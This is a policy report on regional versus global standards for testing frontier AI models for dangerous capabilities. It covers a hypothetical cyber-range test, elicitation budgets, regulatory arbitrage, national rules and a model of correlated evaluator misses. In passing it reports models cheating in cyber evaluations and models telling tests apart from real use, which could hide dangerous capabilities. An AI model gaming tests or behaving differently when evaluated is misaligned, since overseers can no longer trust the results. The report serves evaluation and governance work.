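# Regional versus global standards for frontier model safety evaluations

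## What an evaluation standard fixes, and what can differ between regions

Safety evaluations of frontier models test whether the most capable AI models could cause severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a weapon or by breaking into computer networks. Developers run them before releasing a model, and governments increasingly run their own. Britain and the United States founded institutes for this work in 2023. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts eleven jurisdictions that now have such an institute or something similar. These bodies have no common binding rules. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary and that a few jurisdictions had begun turning some practices into law. Because each region is writing its own rules, governments have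 to decide how far to work towards a single global regime and how far to accept several.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Some definitions also include potential danger. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), for example, counts only highly capable models that could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The broader definition is more useful here because the tests are meant to find out whether a model is dangerous. Under either definition, the set of frontier models changes quickly, so a rule that listed them by name would be out of date within a year. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier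 models released four to seven months earlier.

### One evaluation, from threat to decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. A hypothetical case shows the parts of one. A developer is about to release a model called Lantern, and a government institute has three weeks to find out whether Lantern could break into an organisation's network by itself.

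The institute starts by writing down a threat in which a criminal gang with little technical skill gets one staff password at a regional hospital and uses Lantern for the rest of the attack. This description determines what will count as evidence. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the shared guidance of ten governments' testing bodies, puts the steps in the same order. Evaluators decide why they are testing, then define the exact ability they want to measure, and only then choose a test.

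The institute's engineers then build the task, which is a simulated hospital network, or cyber range, of 25 machines with a 24-step attack that runs from the stolen password to control of the backups. The closest real counterpart is The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used The Last Ones in July 2026 to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In the published assessment, CAISI (2026) pointed out that the range has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a way in that its builders included on purpose. A model that completes the attack has therefore shown that it can attack small, weakly defended networks, but not that it can attack a well-defended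 one such as a bank's.

Then the institute has to bring out the most Lantern can do. The effort, tools and prompting it uses for this are called elicitation. Elicitation includes switching off the model's refusals, giving it suitable software, and deciding how many tokens it may use. Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and they are the usual measure of how much computing a test allows. Suppose the institute allows 5 million tokens per attempt, and Lantern stalls around step 9 and never finishes. With 50 million, the same model reaches step 16 on average and completes the attack in two attempts out of ten.

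Gaps of this size occur in practice. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the cyber tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time from about two hours of human work to 14. No model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used three deliberately simple aids: larger budgets, automatic summaries of earlier work so that the model could keep going, and permission to resubmit answers. It describes the capabilities these aids brought out as a lower bound. Developers' own tests have the same weakness. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says that its cyber tests, which gave the model only two basic command tools, may have underestimated what it could do with better ones.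 A low score can therefore reflect either a weak model or a test that gave the model too few resources, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

Scoring involves some judgment. Lantern scores 20% if the institute counts only complete break-ins and 67% if it gives credit for each step. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, but it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and an attacker who can make ten attempts needs only one success. Someone also has to read the records of the runs, because a recorded success may not show the skill that the evaluator set out to measure. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

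The institute now compares the result with a capability threshold, the level of measured ability at which a rule or policy requires further safeguards or a halt. Real thresholds are usually written as sentences, and companies word them differently. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives the first of Meta's two cyber thresholds as the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network that follows best security practice. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. The imitation hospital is too easy to show whether a model meets either threshold. AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero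 Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke through in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled. That is much closer to what the two thresholds describe, though someone still has to judge whether one simulated network stands for "many" real systems.

The last step is to decide whether to release Lantern as it is, release it with stronger safeguards, restrict it to vetted customers, or hold it back. Much depends on what happens when there is doubt about the danger. While it was still testing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level, so it stepped up its testing of safeguards and security controls. Under a policy of acting only once a test had proved the danger, the company could have waited.

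### Four things a standard can fix

A standard for tests like this one can fix four things independently: the method of measurement, the threshold, who tests and with what access, and the legal consequence of the result. The table shows Lantern in two invented regions, North and South, which in each row differ on one item and match on the other three.

| Item in dispute | North | South | What follows for Lantern |
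|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 50 million tokens an attempt | 5 million tokens an attempt | Two full break-ins in ten attempts in North, none in South |
| Threshold | One full break-in in ten attempts | Five in ten | Lantern crosses North's threshold and stays under South's |
| Tester and access | Government institute, refusals switched off | Contractor, public version only | The institute sees the break-ins; the contractor sees mostly refusals |
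| Legal consequence | No release until stronger safeguards pass a second test | The developer publishes the result | Both regions know the same thing, and only North can stop the release |

Governments have made the most progress on agreeing how to test models. The members of NAAIMES are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, whose companies make the best open-weight models, is not a member. NAAIMES guidance covers how to design a test, elicit capability and check an automatic grader. It does not cover how to interpret results, so the members have not agreed on any score at which somebody must act. It also excludes tests of agents (models that use tools over many steps), such as the hospital test, although NAAIMES expects much of its advice to apply to them.

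Disagreement about method also stops one region from using another's evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that unstandardised tests produce safety evidence that outsiders struggle to verify or reproduce. Even competent evaluators can leave quite different impressions of the same model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports success on 63% of the company's easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the hardest class. A reader of that assessment would think the model still had much to learn, while a reader of AISI's Zero Energy result might think the available tests were no longer hard enough for it.

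Evaluators' access to a model can matter as much as their skill. AISI and CAISI disabled the system-level safeguards of American closed models to measure the models' full capabilities. The same institutes could run only a selection of tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, and CAISI warned that its estimate of the model's overall cyber ability was less certain because it came from a single benchmark.

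A technical standard has no legal force of its own. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* explains that standards are mostly voluntary until policymakers refer to them in regulation. The same test could therefore be optional in one region and compulsory in another. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* treats this arrangement as workable and even attractive, since companies would at least have only one kind of test to prepare for.

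### From one authority to unconnected regimes

The choice between global and regional standards thus covers a range of arrangements. The most global is a single world authority that tests every frontier model and rules on the result. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and treats harmonisation among the national institutes as a step towards it. Lantern would face one test and one decision, with no second examiner to check them.

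Harmonisation without a central authority is looser. North and South run the hospital test in the same way, but each judges the result for itself.

Under mutual recognition, each region accepts the other's approvals or test results, so a pass in South counts in North. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends mutual recognition of governance rules, with regular updates, to close the gaps left by divergent national standards. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries on the routine arrangements that support it, including whether the national accreditation body has joined an international recognition agreement, whether regulators have signed cooperation agreements on AI, and whether they have conducted joint investigations. Accepting that a foreign laboratory is competent is a much smaller step than accepting its government's decision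 to approve a model for release.

Reliance requires less trust. South reads North's report on Lantern and gives it weight, but may require one more test and still makes its own decision. At the far end are unconnected regimes, in which each region decides whether to test and does not see what the others found. Many arrangements are possible between that and uniformity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that coordination does not require identical regulation, provided somebody attends to the gaps that open when companies develop, deploy and use a model across borders.

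Any of these arrangements also needs members, and "international" groups often include far fewer than all countries. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three options: the ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI in 2024, a group built around the United States and China, and the broad membership of the main international standards committee for AI. It rates the Seoul group high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and the broad committee low on speed and expertise but high on legitimacy. It considers safety thresholds best suited to the Seoul group, because they reflect how much risk like-minded governments will accept, and incident response plans better suited to the group built around the United States and China. If that is right, safety thresholds, which bear most directly on whether Lantern is released,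 are among the hardest items to standardize globally.

### Regulatory arbitrage

When rules differ between regions, a developer can engage in regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing where, when or in what form to develop or release a product so that weaker rules apply. If North's rules are strict and South's are lax, Lantern's developer can do this in five ways.

1. Move the company, or the part of it that trains models, to South. This helps only if North's rules depend on where the developer is; if they apply to whatever is on sale in North, the move achieves little.
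2. Withhold Lantern from North altogether. North's residents lose the product, while North's hospitals stay within reach of anyone who uses it from South.
3. Release in South now and in North later. For some months North has the same exposure, and by the time its institute reports, the model is already in wide use.
4. Keep Lantern internal. The developer puts it to work on its own software and research, and rules that begin at release never apply.
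5. Choose the friendliest evaluator. If any approved tester will do, the developer can pick the one that allows 5 million tokens, and nobody has to lie.

The remedies also differ. Adopting a common threshold with common consequences removes most of the reason for the first three, but does nothing about the fourth if the common rules also start to apply at release. Mutual recognition can make the fifth worse, because a pass from the most lenient examiner then counts everywhere.

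A company's motive is also hard to establish. It may launch late in a region because of privacy law, translation or a shortage of computing power, and from outside this looks the same as avoiding a safety test, so a late launch alone is weak evidence of arbitrage.

### Two questions, and no experiment

Every body of evidence on this subject needs to be checked separately for whether it bears on catching dangerous capabilities and whether it bears on arbitrage, because an arrangement can do well on one and badly on the other. A single global test with a budget of 5 million tokens would leave Lantern's developer no laxer region to launch in, but Lantern would pass it everywhere. With several unconnected regimes, one might well find the problem, though how likely that is depends on how similar the evaluators' mistakes are. The developer might then launch somewhere else.

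Nobody has directly compared a world with regional standards to one with a global standard, and it is hard to see how anybody could, because the handful of frontier developers each respond to all the regions' rules at once. Comparing the years before and after an agreement would be difficult because models improve so quickly. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve The Last Ones completely, in three attempts out of ten. By July Kimi K3 had done so once, and by December two models were beating a much harder range in every run they completed. If evaluators found more dangers after an agreement than before it, the most likely reason would be that the newer models had more of them.

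The outcome of interest is also partly hidden, because a capability that every evaluator misses goes unrecorded until somebody uses it. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected in testing. A regime may therefore have few recorded failures because it works well or because its evaluators haven't looked hard enough.

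## The evaluation rules now in force in each region

As of December 2026, the European Union has the most demanding rules on frontier model evaluation. The United States combines voluntary federal testing with state laws that are mostly about disclosure. Britain has a capable testing institute, but it has no statutory basis. China requires a check before launch, mainly of the content a chatbot produces. South Korean law includes a brief requirement to assess risk, and Japan requires no tests. None of these jurisdictions requires developers to get a government ruling on dangerous capabilities before releasing a model.

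### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate models below that threshold. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the capability condition or after they learn that it will, which can happen during training.

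Developers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The Act does not specify a test, score or token budget. Much of the detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that gives its signatories a recognised way to demonstrate compliance. Most large American developers signed it in 2025. Meta refused, so it has to demonstrate compliance by other means.

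The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capability; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Evaluators must elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. Before release, the developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report with the results and its reasons for finding the risk acceptable.

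Signatories must also bring in outside evaluators, with two exceptions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains in its comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 that a developer can do without them if the model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find adequate experts. The second exception could matter a good deal, because few organisations can test a frontier model.

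Under the Code, each developer defines its own risk tiers and justifies the level of risk it accepts. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that developers also largely decide what counts as an adequate justification. One of the paper's examples is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained to refuse dangerous requests. A refusal during a capability test therefore does not show whether the model could have complied, and OpenAI decided to count refusals as successes. This is the cautious choice because it risks overstating the model's ability rather than missing it. A less cautious developer might count the same refusals as failures and report a lower score.

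Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to check whether developers comply with the Act. Article 91 lets it demand documents. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the documents are not enough to assess compliance or when the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model for these evaluations, including the source code. Under Article 93 it can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines for breaking these rules can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

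The EU rules only partly cover internal deployment. The Act applies to models on the EU market, and one of its recitals excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, provided that no product or service for others depends on it and it doesn't affect people's rights. The Code's risk assessment starts during development if the developer intends to release the model, but a model used only for internal research could fall outside the rules altogether.

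A harmonised European standard may one day replace the Code, which the Act lets developers rely on only until such a standard exists. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have so far concentrated on high-risk systems such as hiring software. The international AI standards committee run by ISO and the IEC has published ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage AI, and ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI's risks. Both cover an organisation's processes, so a company can earn certification under ISO/IEC 42001 without anyone testing whether its model can break into a network.

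### The United States

Federal testing depends on voluntary agreements with companies. According to CSIS, CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. CAISI also changed its name again after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their non-statutory documents (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By late October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Most of its published work uses the older name, and the name change did not give it the power to require tests.

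CAISI's influence comes from its methods. With the company Scale AI, it has produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn tests that are widely distributed. Keeping them private makes the results more trustworthy but the test harder to share with other regions. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has since published draft guidance on measuring uplift, the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. The draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February.

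Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a second federal channel, for cyber capabilities. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to build a classified benchmarking process, and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Under the order, none of this may be read as a mandatory licence. This is the only rule compared here in which a government sets a threshold for a dangerous capability. Foreign regulators can't simply adopt the threshold because it is classified, and crossing it only identifies a model as one the government would like to see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026)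 adds that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, so no qualified outsider can catch its errors.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (29 September 2026) is a set of voluntary promises about oversight inside companies. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The government's December statement lists SpaceX instead of xAI, which SpaceX had acquired earlier in the year. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and board scrutiny.

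The Accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies agreed on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for completing any work. The White House wants the controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These controls concern how a model behaves, so a company could have excellent ones without ever measuring whether its model could help somebody make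 a weapon.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," a voluntary document that the White House and leading AI companies released. This is most likely the Accord under another name, because Londono was writing two weeks after the Accord was signed and the description fits it, but it could be a companion text.

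The federal government can also impose binding restrictions. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The directive did not create a general duty to test the models.

The binding duties come from the states. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. (CSIS gives January 2027, but that is when New York's law starts.) SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.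 They choose the tests and don't need an outside evaluator, but they must disclose whether they used one. SB 53 goes further than the EU rules on internal deployment because it requires the framework to address it and developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their risk assessments. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version uses California's size test and much of the same structure, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 is the newest of the three. CSIS listed it as approved by June 2026, and *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) grouped Illinois with California and New York in July. SB 315 kept the third-party evaluation requirement that legislators removed from earlier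 versions of the California and New York bills.

It is unclear how much the Illinois requirement demands. CSIS describes it as third-party evaluation, while Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls it independent verification of key disclosures. If a developer tested its model with too small a token budget, an outside evaluator might rerun the test and find a danger the developer missed. An auditor verifying disclosures would confirm that the developer ran the test it described, and could find nothing wrong.

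The federal government also opposes all three laws. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Britain, China, South Korea and Japan

Britain's AISI runs some of the hardest tests anywhere, but it has no statutory power to demand access to a model. Developers give it access by agreement, often before release, and can refuse. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the institute pre-release access to Mythos 5.1.

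China is the strictest on timing, because in practice a chatbot cannot launch there until the company has completed a security assessment and filed with the cyberspace authorities. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require both steps from any company that offers the public a service able to influence opinion or mobilise people. A national standard, GB/T 45654, lists 31 risks to check, including subversive content, discrimination and breaches of trade secrets. The company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. These tests assess content and do not measure whether the model could break into a network or help a novice make a pathogen.

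The Interim Measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover internal deployment. Publishing a model's weights for download probably would not be enough to trigger the assessment either, although many of the best Chinese models reach the rest of the world this way.

Chinese experts have recommended more than the law requires. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) calls for dangerous-capability evaluations before deployment wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, and for capability thresholds set in advance. It is the report of a World Internet Conference programme with contributors from Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax.

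South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. If a model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train and meets some further conditions, its developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The developer does not need an outside evaluator or approval before release. If the developer falls short, the ministry can order a correction, and ignoring the order can bring a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. The government announced a grace period of at least a year on fines.

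Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government look into cases of harm and offer guidance. It has no penalties. Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes voluntary guides to evaluation.

### The rules side by side

| Place | Trigger | Required tests | Outside evaluator | Timing | Internal deployment | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
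| EU | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | State-of-the-art evaluation; the Code adds four named risks | Yes under the Code, with two exceptions; the Commission can also test | Report by release; no approval needed | Partly | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or recall |
| US federal | Company's consent; classified cyber threshold | None compulsory | Government testers and an Accord auditor, both voluntary | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No duty | None |
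| California, New York, Illinois | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue in California and New York | Developer's own assessment of catastrophic risk | Optional in California and New York, compulsory in Illinois | Summary published by release in California | Yes in California | Up to $1 million per violation in California, $3 million for repeats in New York |
| Britain | Company's consent | None compulsory | AISI, by agreement | By agreement | By agreement | None |
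| China | Public service able to influence opinion | Content tests covering 31 risks | Cyberspace authorities review the filing | Before public launch | No | Correction order, suspension of service |
| South Korea | 10²⁶ operations and further conditions | Risk assessment across the model's life | No | No fixed point before release | No express rule | Correction order, then up to 30 million won |
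| Japan | None | None | No | None | No | None |

A threshold of 10²⁵ operations covers many more models than one of 10²⁶. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above the higher threshold and about fifteen between the two. CSIS concludes that California's law would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That is probably an undercount, because developers seldom publish how much computing they used and Epoch can list only the models it has an estimate for. Regulators face the same difficulty and may depend on developers to find out whether the law applies.

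### One model, four places

Lantern, the imagined model from the hospital test, illustrates the differences. In this example, its developer is based in California, has signed the EU Code, earns $2 billion a year and used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train it. The developer plans to launch the model on the same day in the EU, California, Britain and, through a local partner, China.

The EU Code and California's law both call for an assessment of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and AISI would probably want to assess the same three risks. The developer can run its tests once and write up the results separately for the EU and California. Only the EU's outside evaluators, and AISI if the developer invites it, would evaluate Lantern themselves.

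Other evaluation work would be specific to one region. Only the EU would ask for tests of harmful manipulation. California would ask about the risks of using Lantern inside the company. In China, the partner would test the model on its own bank of questions, and the other three regions would learn almost nothing from a good result about how Lantern would perform in hospitals.

If the developer allows only 5 million tokens per attempt, Lantern can't complete the break-in. In the EU, that limit would break the Code's elicitation rule if a criminal gang could afford a larger budget, and the AI Office could object if it noticed. In California, the limit would be legal unless the developer had promised more in its published framework. AISI would probably find the problem by testing with its own token budget, but the developer would have to invite it to test, and it couldn't stop the release. The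 Chinese authorities wouldn't ask about break-ins.

The four sets of rules omit several tests that seem important. None requires a particular cyber range or a minimum token budget. None requires an outsider to test Lantern before the developer starts using it internally, or a second government to repeat the first one's work. If AISI found the break-ins, no rule would require it to tell the AI Office.

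The rules also differ on incident reporting. Suppose a gang uses Lantern to shut down a hospital's systems for a week and nobody dies. The EU Code calls for a report within two days of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents and 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger, but this attack probably wouldn't count because it falls well short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The maximum fine in the EU is 3% of turnover, or $60 million for a company of this size, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

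### How much the rules have converged

CSIS finds that frontier AI rules are converging on four measures: developers write a safety framework, publish it, assess their models' risks and reduce those risks. All four appear in some form in each of the nine documents it compared, which are six American state bills, the EU Code, the Seoul commitments that companies signed in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic.

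The finding holds for the EU and the American states but is weaker elsewhere. South Korea requires developers to assess and reduce risks, but the results go to a ministry. China requires an assessment of quite different risks. Britain, Japan and the US federal government make none of the four compulsory.

CSIS points out that the nine documents also had overlapping authors and advisers. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill, and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani helped lead another of the Code's groups and co-wrote the report that shaped California's later law. Many of the same companies and campaign groups commented throughout. The documents' agreement on the four measures is therefore weaker evidence that the measures are right than if nine governments had reached it separately. Anything these people and groups overlooked could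 also be missing from all nine documents.

The four shared measures are also fairly general. None fixes a test method or sets a threshold above which a developer has to hold a model back. In the EU and California, developers largely make those choices themselves, so testing may vary more between two companies under the same law than within one company under two laws. Aligning the legal texts further would not change that unless the new text specified test methods and thresholds.

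A company gains little by leaving the EU to avoid the AI Act, which applies to whatever is on sale there. But companies can still exploit the conditions that trigger the rules. Keeping a model internal may take it outside the EU's rules. A developer can avoid California's main duties by building a small, efficient model that stays under 10²⁶ operations, or by having revenue below $500 million. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. The Commission's power to designate a smaller model is the best remedy for this problem in any of these texts, but someone has to notice the model first.

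### Application of the rules

The texts of the rules show little about how officials apply them. The Commission's enforcement powers are four months old, and a regulator may have the power to test a model without having enough skilled staff to do it. Qiao and colleagues reviewed the arrangements of 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling deployment or for sharing incident reports.

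The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders can't tell from the executive order what the government tests for in practice, or how often companies agree to testing.

Lehane wrote in July that the federal government was already testing models even though its framework was incomplete.

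## Theory: do several evaluators catch more than one?

Two evaluators catch at least as many dangers as either would alone, provided that a warning from one is enough and neither grows careless because the other exists. A fairer comparison is with a single evaluator that has their combined staff, money and access. Whether two evaluators catch more than that one depends mostly on how often they both miss the same danger.

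### The chance that both miss

Suppose institutes in North and South both test a series of dangerous models, and each institute misses the danger with probability q. If their misses are independent, both miss with probability q². But misses tend to coincide, and the correlation r measures how strongly. When r = 0, a miss in North doesn't change the probability of a miss in South, and when r = 1, the institutes miss exactly the same dangers.

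To derive the general formula, give each institute a score of 1 when it misses and 0 when it doesn't. The average score is q and the variance is q(1−q). The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both miss, minus q². Since the two variances are equal, the correlation is this covariance divided by q(1−q). Rearranging gives:

**probability that both miss = q² + r·q(1−q)**

We can think of r as the share of cases in which South reproduces North's result, perhaps because both rely on the same faulty tool, while in the remaining cases South works independently. Both then miss with probability r·q + (1−r)·q², which is the same formula. A correlation of 0.5 therefore gives the same probability that both miss as having South copy North's answer half the time.

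Suppose North and South each miss 30% of dangers, so either one alone would catch 70%. (All the figures for these two institutes are illustrative, since nobody knows what share a real institute misses.) If their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), 9% of dangers get past both institutes, and the pair catches 91%. If r = 0.5, the share that gets past both is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5%, and the pair catches 80.5%.

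If the institutes merge and the merged body catches 85%, it misses 15%. The pair misses more than that when 0.09 + 0.21r exceeds 0.15, which happens when r is above about 0.29. This break-even point is very sensitive to how much the merger helps. It rises to about 0.52 if the merged body catches only 80%, and falls to about 0.05 if it catches 90%.

### One approval or two

A second evaluator also adds false alarms. If each evaluator wrongly objects to 5% of safe models, and a single objection blocks release, two independent evaluators block 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of safe models.

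*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines the same trade-off in organisations that choose between projects. It compares a "polyarchy", where either of two firms can accept a project, with a "hierarchy", where two bureaus must both accept it. If each firm or bureau accepts a given project with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability p(2−p) and the hierarchy with probability p². The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones. For frontier models, the system is a hierarchy if either institute can block release and a polyarchy if one approval is enough.

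| Correlation r | Dangerous models stopped if either institute can block | Safe models blocked if either can block | Dangerous models stopped if one approval is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 9.75% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 85.75% | 8.6% | 54.25% |
| 0.5 | 80.5% | 7.4% | 59.5% |
| 0.75 | 75.25% | 6.2% | 64.75% |
| 1 | 70% | 5% | 70% |

The table uses the same correlation for misses and for false alarms. Its last column matters for regional standards because releasing a model in one region can expose every region to it. If South approves Lantern and the developer publishes its weights, North's objection protects nobody. Two independent institutes would then stop 49% of dangerous models, while one institute with authority everywhere would stop 70%. Independence helps when any alarm can halt the release but hurts when a developer needs only one pass.

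The choice between the two rules depends on the models the institutes disagree about. Sah and Stiglitz show that the difference in profit between their two organisations equals the expected profit on projects with mixed reviews. If errors are independent, North and South would disagree on 42% of dangerous models and 9.5% of safe ones. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, the disputed models include about 22 safe ones for each dangerous one. Blocking every disputed model is then worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than 22 times as much harm as holding up a safe one. The ratio seems very likely to be higher than that for a model that could help somebody start an epidemic.

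A second check can also make the first one laxer. When Sah and Stiglitz let the screeners choose their own standards, those in the hierarchy set a lower bar than those in the polyarchy because they knew somebody else would check the same project. This is sensible in their model, where the screeners' errors are independent and a very strict double check would reject too many good projects, but less so when the second screener has the same blind spots. If the institutes in North and South each relax until they miss 40% of dangers, and their misses are correlated at r = 0.5, the pair catches 72%, barely more than one careful institute would catch alone.

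### Programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped to get very reliable programs by asking several teams to write the same program separately, then combining their outputs by vote. This approach, known as N-version programming, depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested that assumption.

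Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared each program's 241 results per case with those of a reference program.

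Six of the programs never failed, and only four failed on more than one case in a thousand. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Using two universities didn't prevent shared faults, since every one in the preliminary analysis appeared at both. The student with the most experience of such systems wrote a program that shared several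 faults with the others.

Knight and Leveson offer two explanations that could carry over to AI evaluation. Some parts of a problem are harder for everybody, and ordinary testing may remove individual mistakes first and leave the shared ones. A developer's own tests probably do something similar, so when a government institute receives a model, an unusually large share of the unnoticed dangers are likely to be ones that evaluators in general find hard to detect.

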